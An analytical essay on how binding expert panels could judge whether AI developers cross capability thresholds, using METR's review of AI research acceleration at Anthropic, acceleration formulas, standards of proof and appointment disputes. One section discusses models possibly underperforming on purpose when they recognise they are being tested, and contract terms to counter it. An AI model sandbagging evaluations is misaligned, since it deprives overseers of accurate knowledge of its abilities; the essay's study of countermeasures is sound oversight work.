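The review was part of a larger investigation. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, which removes one source of influence, though an evaluator can have other ties to a company. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

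METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. On 15 October, while the work was under way, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

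METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By METR's own account, the redactions covered more than half of the evidence that had most informed its findings.

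Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason, because a report explaining exactly how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic might help competitors do the same and so spread the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy, and it decided how much to remove. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR could check whether it had removed too much.

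According to Cotra, the redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the continued acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, and Zinner lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material. Anthropic's definition requires a judgement on whether AI caused the doubling, whether the doubling will lead to more acceleration and, if nobody has observed it yet, whether to expect it. The public could see part of the case for a doubling but much less of the evidence on the rest of the definition.

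Redaction damages a reviewer's work more than it would a panel's, because a reviewer can influence events only by persuading people, who need to see the evidence. A panel's ruling would bind the developer even if the public saw only a summary, and the panel could give its full reasons to the parties and a regulator in confidence. The public would have to trust that those reasons were sound, so a panel that relied on secret evidence would need stronger guarantees of independence than one whose work anyone could check.

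### Was progress twice as fast?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

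| Analysis reported by Bot Mutiny | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range of estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The main estimate is below two, but the confidence interval extends well above it, so the benchmark data alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On this evidence, a developer required to prove that it had not crossed the threshold would fail, and a regulator required to prove that it had would probably fail too. Anthropic's policy does not assign the burden of proof for the doubling, although it requires only a "plausible" link to automation.

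METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The index may understate the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one. More data from the same index would not necessarily settle this, because the two explanations differ over how to interpret the scores.

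Mowshowitz reports that access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. On public models alone, he says, one could argue that the underlying rate had not changed. He also says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to Lorica, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings support the view that the acceleration met the threshold's criteria for cause and continuation.

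The baseline could be the weak point. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company achieved without significant help from AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, and METR thought such factors had probably influenced the acceleration late that year. That faster pace belongs in the baseline only if it lasted for at least three generations of models before AI began to contribute significantly. If it did, current progress might be well short of double the baseline rate. A panel would need to settle this before it could rely on its calculation.

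Cotra did not address that problem. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. On 6 November, she concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" is close enough to double and METR's baseline is the right one, but it was one person's opinion, formed without most of the evidence METR considered important.

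### Anthropic declares a crossing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR worked, and it had to explain the threshold to investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, describes a sale of 825 million shares by the company and some of its existing shareholders at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Companies can be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus, which gives them a reason to disclose bad news that a voluntary safety policy does not.

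Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

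The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected pace of research. People discussing the same threshold were answering different questions.

| Date in 2026 | Whose judgement | What they judged | Answer |
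|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, in public | Research speed up to 15 July | Significantly faster, but not yet twofold |
| 5 November | METR | Models of 15 July | A crossing is plausible |
| 5 November | METR | Progress since October 2025 | Probably about twice the earlier rate |
| 6 November | Cotra | METR's public findings against Anthropic's policy | Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold |
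| 9 November | Anthropic, in a system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Future models and overall progress | The company has met the threshold |

Anthropic declared the crossing five days after METR published, but the timing does not establish that METR caused the change. Anthropic had its own data and forecasts, and had already warned investors on 2 November that a crossing was imminent. It may equally have learned something from METR during the eleven weeks. Either way, the company made the decision, and it could have continued to say no.

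Nobody had the power to settle the matter before then. METR had better evidence than any other outsider, but its terms of access did not make its conclusions binding. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment in its policy, and says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That could provide the evidence, but someone would still have to interpret it.

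METR took eleven weeks, a respectable pace for expert determination and close to the twelve-week timetable that MacGregor and Maclay describe for disputes over company accounts. But it published its view of the July models sixteen weeks after the date in question, when Anthropic already had newer ones. If a developer can keep building while the experts work, even a binding panel's ruling on one model may arrive when its successors are already in use.

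A panel could also have struggled to assess Anthropic's declaration, because outsiders can test a current model but the company relied on expectations about models that the filing did not identify. The filing also did not say how much acceleration the company expected, or when. Allowing for expectations is sensible, because faster progress appears in benchmark results only after the research that caused it. But an expert reviewing such a forecast would need the company's internal projections, which Anthropic kept out of METR's public report.

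The consequences of the declaration were also unclear, and Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". The company's policy requires an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared that it met the threshold as a company, but according to its system card, Mythos 5.2 did not. Read literally, the policy could allow Anthropic to acknowledge dramatic acceleration and still argue that no existing model triggers the mandatory review. But the policy also states that the threshold is intended to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, which supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer decides which reading is right.

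## How should the question put to the experts be written?

Experts can bind the parties only on the question put to them. If a panel had been asked only whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had met Anthropic's threshold for automated research, it could have answered no without settling whether Anthropic itself had met it. The parties therefore need to write the question carefully, before anyone knows which answer a given wording will favour.

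### What the question must fix

Whoever writes the question should start by naming the quantity in dispute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which neither figure measures. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much more productive its model Mythos made them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it, which readers need to know to interpret the result.

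Once the parties have chosen the quantity, they have seven more things to settle. The table compares vague wording with wording that a panel could apply. The figures in it are invented.

| What to fix | Wording that invites a dispute | Wording a panel could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and tools | "The developer's latest model" | A version identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, without its safeguards and with a listed set of tools |
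| Baseline | "Compared with existing tools" | Compared with the tools on a list dated 1 January 2025 |
| Test protocol | "Appropriate tests" | 30 attempts at a named version of a named test, with a stated scoring rule |
| Elicitation effort | "Reasonable effort" | At least 100 million tokens an attempt, after two weeks of adapting the model to the task |
| Date | "At present" | As the model stood on the day of the referral, whether or not it was on sale |
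| Standard of proof | "If the panel is satisfied" | If the panel puts the probability of a crossing above 20 per cent |
| Inconclusive evidence | No provision | The duties apply until a panel finds that the model has not crossed the threshold |

A question about a developer's progress has to specify whether unreleased models count, because including them can change the answer. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's pace looked faster once METR counted the company's unreleased models.

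Choosing the baseline is harder. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021, and a fixed date like that becomes less relevant every year. But a moving baseline is worse, because if the panel compares each model only with the one before it, small steps can add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues fix the baseline period for their research threshold for a similar reason. If someone kept recalculating the normal rate of progress as progress sped up, models might never break the trend.

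The result also depends on the period and measure chosen. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A baseline that ends before those models arrived will therefore tend to show a larger speed-up than one that includes them.

### A number, a judgement or a presumption

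In the simplest trigger, the parties agree on a measurement and a numerical limit, and the panel only has to check whether the developer took the measurement properly. Both sides can predict the result, so most cases would never reach a panel.

A numerical threshold may measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

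A model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit set at 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3. Developers could also change the measured loss by training or evaluating a model differently, and a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

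At the other extreme, the parties can describe an ability in words and let the panel judge whether a model has it. OpenAI's "meaningful" help to a novice and Google DeepMind's test of AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" are both descriptions of this kind. A developer cannot easily train a model to stay just below a description, and courts are reluctant to second-guess an expert on a matter of degree. But nobody can predict the ruling, and two competent panels might disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

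Under a mixed trigger, the panel presumes that a model has crossed the threshold if it reaches a set number, unless the developer proves otherwise. The EU similarly presumes that a model trained with enough computation has high-impact capabilities. The contract should limit the permitted rebuttals, for example to showing that the test was faulty or that the model had seen the answers in training. Otherwise the developer will dispute everything and the number will achieve little.

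The presumption should also apply only to models that reach the number. A model that falls short may still be dangerous, so the panel should be free to find, on other evidence, that it has crossed the threshold. This makes the trigger less predictable for developers, but it removes most of the incentive to train a model to score just under the number.

A mixed trigger is the best choice where a decent test exists. Cybersecurity has one in the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that a model crosses by completing the whole attack even once. In biology they found no test that is hard enough for current models, is widely validated and covers the whole path to a weapon. Leading models score about 52 per cent on a virology test on which experts average about 22 per cent, so expert-level performance on that test no longer distinguishes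 between frontier models. For now, a biological question will have to rely mainly on the panel's judgement.

### A formula for acceleration

Anterola and colleagues also propose a numerical threshold for automated AI research that the three leading companies might all accept. OpenAI's threshold requires a new generation of model to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace to last "several months". Anthropic's requires progress at double the normal rate, measured over a year. If "several" means three, both require twelve months of extra progress, since three months at five times the normal rate produce fifteen months' progress and a year at double the rate produces twenty-four. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either.

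They chose the fivefold version. It compares a company's new model with an earlier one that was its best at the time:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the earlier and later models on a capability index, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, so r is the number of points gained per year. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the two releases are at least three months apart. If the previous model was released less than three months before the later one, the comparison uses the most recent model that is old enough.

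Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. Their baseline rate was 16.36 points a year, based on the rise from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Earlier model | Score | Days before Mythos | Points gained | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
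| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 16 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 9 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos, so the official ratio is 2.66. Both ratios are well below five. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold from Opus 4.5. But if the threshold had been three, the choice of comparison model would have determined whether Mythos crossed it.

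Anthropic calculates its ratio differently. It fits one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the Mythos system card. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With other breaks the ratio reaches 4.3, according to *Overview*, a companion summary, which adds that Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research, not AI. A panel could therefore have placed Mythos on either side of a twofold limit by choosing a different break.

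Even the baseline is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a trend line to many models, but they used only two in this calculation. They also took the scores from a PDF and warn that they are imprecise. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138, but oaoage, citing Kaplan's December article, puts it at 140. Changing only that score to 140 would cut the official ratio from 2.66 to 2.37. The discrepancy may come from reading the chart or from a later version of the index, which may have changed other scores too. A contract should therefore name the version of the index and attach the scores. Anthropic had to revise the wording of its *System Card* (2026) the day after publication to distinguish its private version of the index from the public one.

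A developer can manipulate dates more easily than scores. If Anthropic had held Mythos back for another 60 days, the same 16 points would have produced a ratio of 1.84. Anterola and colleagues would ideally count from the day a model becomes available inside the company, which is also when it can start to speed up research. Outsiders rarely know that date, so the developer would have to record it and give the panel the records.

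The formula does not account for what caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power also departed from its trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs and how a company allocates its computing power, and a panel could use these measures too. Alternatively, the parties could ask only about speed. Faster progress makes other dangers arrive sooner whatever its cause, and the panel could skip the part of METR's inquiry that depended most on confidential evidence. However, a company could then cross the threshold merely by buying more chips, so the duties triggered by crossing it should make sense in that case too.

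### How sure must the panel be?

A panel will often be able to give only a probability that a model has crossed a threshold, so the contract has to specify how high the probability must be. The answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability of a crossing, C1 the cost of a false alarm and C2 the cost of a miss. Declaring a crossing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the panel is wrong only if there was no crossing. Declaring that there was none has an expected cost of p × C2. The panel should therefore declare a crossing when

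p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, the "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil cases. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

In its work at Anthropic, for example, METR estimated that progress was running at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is two. If the true figure follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios because they cannot fall below zero), the interval's width determines the curve's spread. The curve's centre is debatable because 1.9 is below the interval's geometric midpoint, √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05.

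| Centre of the curve | Probability that the rate is at least double | Crossing at a cut-off of 0.5? | Crossing at a cut-off of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, the main estimate | 0.37 | No | Yes |
| 2.05, the interval's midpoint | 0.56 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.4, the estimate with all developers' models, assuming the same spread | 0.01 | No | No |

These figures show that a panel using the 0.5 cut-off could reach either answer from the same interval, depending on a statistical choice that most contracts would not specify. At 0.2 that choice makes no difference. But a lower cut-off cannot make up for an unclear data set. If the panel includes other companies' models, the probability falls to about 0.01, and the answer at 0.2 changes from yes to no. The figures are not an estimate of whether Anthropic crossed its threshold, because they treat a confidence interval as a spread of probabilities, ignore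 METR's wider uncertainty, and cover only the speed of progress, not its cause.

The parties, or the legislature, should choose the ratio of C2 to C1, because it expresses how much danger people are willing to accept. The panel's expertise is in estimating p. Nobody can measure exactly how bad it would be to miss a biological threshold, but people who reject the formula still have to choose a standard of proof, and any standard implies a ratio. Anterola and colleagues sketch a future biological threshold that a model would cross if it raised an attacker's chance of success by more than a set amount, such as doubling it, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". In the usual statistical sense, this means that more than one simulation in ten exceeds the set amount. The cut-off is then 0.1, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who took the phrase to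 mean nine simulations in ten would apply a cut-off of 0.9, which implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, so a contract should state the probability directly.

The question must also make clear whether the experts are judging the model itself or the developer's evidence about it. In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence the company offered for it. "Is the risk very low?" and "Has the developer shown that the risk is very low?" would therefore have received opposite answers. Asking whether the developer has shown that its model is below the threshold gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence. It also means that if the evidence is inconclusive, the answer is no.

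Under that approach, a cautious panel might never be satisfied. The contract can reduce this problem by attaching lighter duties, such as extra monitoring and a new test within 60 days, to an inconclusive answer, and reserving the full duties for a finding that the model has probably crossed the threshold.

### When a model does worse in tests than it could

All of this assumes that the tests reveal what the model can do, but chance alone can hide an ability. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, a panel that allows it ten attempts will see no success 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With thirty attempts, the figure falls to 4 per cent. Anterola and colleagues note that Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack 3 times out of 10 in one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and 6 times out of 10 in a later one. With so few attempts, that gap could easily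 be luck, but if a contract had set the threshold at success in half of the attempts, the model would have met it only in the later evaluation.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic runs trials in which experts write biological protocols with and without a model's help, and it had set a twofold improvement in advance as its warning level. Claude Opus 4 raised raw scores 1.82-fold in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold that November. In February 2026 Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. That may have been noise, since the trials were small and had no published confidence intervals. But Anterola and colleagues point out that recent system cards describe models as increasingly aware of being evaluated, so Opus 4.6 may have underperformed because it recognised the trial. According to PulseAugur, METR raised a related concern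 in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment of its behaviour.

None of this proves that a model deliberately hid a dangerous ability from a panel. But the developer benefits if testing is weak, and it controls most of what would make the testing stronger. The contract should therefore put the risk of weak testing on the developer in several ways:

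- The developer supplies a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, along with the best prompts and tools its own staff have used.
- It discloses every internal result that is higher than the panel's and certifies that it knows of no others.
- The panel may train the model further on the task, which can reveal an ability that prompts alone do not.
- If there are credible signs that the model recognised a test or held back, the panel treats the score as a minimum and may not use it as evidence that the ability is absent.
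- If the developer fails to provide the access the contract requires, the panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

The contract can also set the presumption below the real danger level. Stelling and colleagues favour safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If the warning level in Anthropic's trials had been 1.8, both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have exceeded it, and nobody would have had to decide whether a result of 1.97 was close enough to two.

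Developers could fairly object that nobody can prove a model has no hidden ability, so every model would fail if there were an unlimited duty to rule one out. The contract should therefore say when the panel can stop testing. For example, it could stop once it has put in the agreed effort and doubling the token limit again no longer improves the score. The developer would then bear the risk from what it controls and from any warning signs the panel finds. If a model passes and someone later shows that it underperformed in the tests, a new panel can reopen the finding.

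A question for a cyber threshold might combine these points as follows. The wording and figures are invented.

> On the date of the referral, could the model identified in Schedule 1 break into a reasonably well-defended company network without human help, if its refusals were removed and it had the tools in Schedule 2? The panel shall presume that it could if the model completes the simulated attack in Schedule 3 at least once in 30 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, unless the developer proves that a fault in the simulation caused the result. Whether or not the presumption arises, the panel shall answer yes if it puts the probability above 0.2. It shall also answer yes if it cannot estimate the probability because the developer has not provided the access in Schedule 4.

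The question has no baseline because it is about what the model can do alone. A version about biology would need one, because it would be about how much the model adds to what a novice could already do.

### Keeping the test up to date

The simulated attack in Schedule 3 will not remain useful for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An outdated test can err in either direction. When a fixed test becomes too easy, every model passes and the presumption applies to all of them. In an acceleration formula, such a test can hide progress, because scores near the ceiling have little room to rise. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already below Mythos Preview's level in April, which made the model's score less certain.

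Replacing a test can change the answer too. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. It used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at about tenfold a year. The new tasks may well be better, but a developer that had agreed to a limit based on the old ones could reasonably complain that someone had changed the limit.

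Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to protect those measures against gaming. That is good practice for an audit, which binds nobody. But when a ruling is binding, the loser can challenge it if the panel changed the test without permission, as the fuel inspector did in *Veba*. Letting the panel change the test however it likes avoids that problem, but then the developer can't tell in advance what its model has to pass.

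A scheduled update would be better than either extreme. Every six months, someone other than the developer would publish a new version of the test, and the panel would use the version in force on the day of the referral. Between updates, the panel could replace the test only if its questions had leaked or the best models had reached its ceiling, and it would have to explain why. If an update was late, the panel could use any test it considered sound. Developers that dislike unpredictable tests would then have a reason to help finish the update instead of delaying it.

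Each update should change the test without moving the threshold. The people revising the test could run the old and new versions on the same set of older models, then choose the new limit that keeps as many of those models as possible on the same side as before. If even that limit matched the old results poorly, the new test would be measuring a different ability, and the parties would have to agree to it as they would to a new threshold.

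The ruling also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions fail. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold should therefore cover only the version, tools and token limit that the panel examined. If the developer retrains the model or gives it a powerful new tool, it would need a new finding before it could treat the model as below the threshold. A finding that the model has crossed the threshold should last until a panel reverses it. Otherwise, the developer could escape its duties by making a small change.

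## Who should sit on the panel, and who should appoint them?

Even a carefully written question leaves much to the expert's judgement, so a party that can choose the expert may get the answer it wants without having the better case. Parties to construction and commercial contracts choose experts in five main ways.

| Method | Speed | Expertise | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract names the expert | Fast, unless the person has died, retired or joined one side | The parties can check it before signing, but it may go out of date | The expert may want more work from one party |
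| The parties agree on someone once a dispute arises | Quick if both want an answer; a party that expects to lose can stall | Suited to the actual dispute | Small while the parties want opposite answers |
| An appointing body chooses | Often a few days | Only as good as the body's list | A party may mislead the body |
| Each side strikes names from a list, and the body picks from the rest | Slower, because both sides need time to respond | Strikes may remove the best-known specialists | Small while the parties want opposite answers |
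| The parties appoint a standing board at the start | Fast, because the members are already in place | Members know the project | Members may grow close to people they meet regularly |

If the parties cannot agree on an expert, many contracts leave the choice to an appointing body such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the Institution of Civil Engineers or, for international contracts, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).

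Letting the parties agree on an expert, or strike names from a list, keeps the expert neutral only when the parties want opposite answers. In a construction dispute, for example, the building's owner will reject a friend of the contractor. But a developer and its investor may both want a model released, and they could then agree on a lenient expert or strike the same strict names. An outside body therefore has to choose the expert unless one of the parties would suffer if a model were wrongly cleared, as an insurer might.

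### How a party can steer a nomination

An appointing body can also go wrong, as *Eurocom Ltd v Siemens Plc* (2014) shows. Siemens had hired Eurocom to install communications systems at two London Underground stations. In their first adjudication, Matthew Molloy decided that Eurocom owed Siemens about £35,000. More than a year later Eurocom started a second one, and its representative, Peter Giles, asked RICS to nominate an adjudicator.

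The application form asked whether any adjudicators would have a conflict of interest. Giles listed thirteen people, including Molloy, whom RICS would normally have nominated again to save time and money. The next day RICS nominated someone else, who awarded Eurocom about £1.6 million. Under its own guidance, RICS should have sent Siemens a copy of the form, but Siemens did not get one for almost seven weeks. Giles later admitted that most of the people he listed had no conflict "as such", and called the list "in effect a pre-emptive rejection list".

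Mr Justice Ramsey refused to enforce the award. He made no final finding of fraud, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses, but he saw a "very strong prima facie case" that Giles had answered the question falsely, deliberately or recklessly. Such fraud would invalidate the nomination whether or not it deceived RICS, and even though Siemens had no complaint about the adjudicator RICS chose. However, Ramsey held that an appointing body has no legal duty to consult the other party.

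RICS now asks applicants to give reasons for each conflict they allege, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Another appointing body, the Technology and Construction Solicitors' Association, ignores requests to exclude people unless there is a genuine legal conflict, according to Mondaq's *Nominating an Adjudicator*. But CMS's *Misrepresentations on nomination form invalidate adjudication* describes a later case in which a company, RNJM, told RICS that it had a payment dispute with an adjudicator who had twice ruled against it. RNJM had not paid his fees, and it gave the court no adequate evidence that it had grounds to dispute them. The court refused to enforce the resulting decision, the first such refusal since *Eurocom*. Parties can still tell RICS that someone would be an "inappropriate" choice, as long as they do not invent a conflict.

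Steering the appointment would be much easier in AI. RICS could exclude thirteen surveyors and still have plenty to choose from, but thirteen exclusions in AI might remove most of the people able to judge whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Since the law does not require consultation, the contract should require the appointing body to show each party's objections to the other and allow a day for a reply.

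### When the judges have money at stake

Financial firms have built a system for credit default swaps in which one decision binds thousands of contracts, and they are now trying to change who makes that decision. A credit default swap works much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay its debts. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if a "credit event" occurs, such as a bankruptcy or certain kinds of debt restructuring. Until 2009, each buyer had to notify each seller, and different pairs could disagree about whether the same event counted. Since then, five regional Determinations Committees have decided each case once for everyone who trades on standard terms.

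*Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters for ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, found that the committees were fast. In five years they considered 142 questions and answered 57 per cent of them within 30 days.

The committees consist of firms that trade the contracts. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three investment firms with votes in most regions, and two clearing houses without votes. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), dealers qualify by trading volume, so the firms with the most business at stake get the seats. Investment firms are chosen partly at random.

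A committee needs at least 80 per cent of the votes to decide whether a credit event has occurred. With eleven voters that means nine, so any three can block a decision. If they do, the question goes to external review, where three independent people hear both sides and give a binding answer.

Critics have long suspected committee members of "voting their book", or voting for whatever makes their own trades pay. GlobalCapital's *ISDA Rejects Claims Of Voter Irregularity* reports that ISDA rejected such claims by traders. Linklaters found no general feeling that the committees often got the answer wrong, although nine of the organisations it consulted were committee members. It still considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the system, because traders have to be confident that members' positions do not affect their votes. Adding more investment firms to the committees would not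 solve this, since they are more likely than dealers to have bet in one direction.

In autumn 2025 the European committee split over whether a credit event had occurred at Ardagh Packaging Finance, whose creditors had agreed to restructure its debts but had not yet completed the deal. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records that members voted 11–0 for three barristers as external reviewers and, at the same meeting, added one of them to the pool of people eligible to serve. Six weeks later the reviewers ruled unanimously that a credit event had already occurred. Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports that this was the first such ruling in almost a decade, that it affected contracts worth more than $3.5 billion, and that it agreed with the committee's minority,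 whose side Jones Day represented.

Lawyers were well suited to the main issue in the External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), which was what one clause of the standard terms meant. But when each side claimed that its reading would work better in the market, the reviewers wrote that they could not reach an informed view without data or expert evidence. A similar panel of lawyers would struggle to assess a model's biological abilities.

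The industry has since begun to move decisions away from trading firms. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) describes a new committee of 18 firms that can change the rules but may not take part in decisions. In October 2025 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) voted for a process that would "generally remove market participant decision making". ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the system and help make that change. The reform is far from complete, because the committees that took office in April 2026 still consisted of trading firms.

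A panel of staff from rival AI laboratories would have conflicts of interest. Its members would know the technology better than almost anyone, but they would gain if a competitor had to delay a release or if the panel set a lenient precedent.

### Europe's panel of sixty

The EU's scientific panel advises on the AI Act but does not make binding decisions, and it has no seats for companies. Its 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. The European Commission chose them for skills such as testing models' capabilities, assessing misuse and cyberattacks, and measuring computing power. Most are academics, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission also sought gender balance and allowed no more than three nationals of any country.

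The panel's national quotas drew criticism before its members were known. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to guarantee each of them at least one expert. They also secured 80 per cent of the seats for the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone fully prepared for the work. He wanted independent evaluators and younger researchers with hands-on experience, and urged the Commission to use an exception that let it leave a country's seat empty if no candidate met the criteria.

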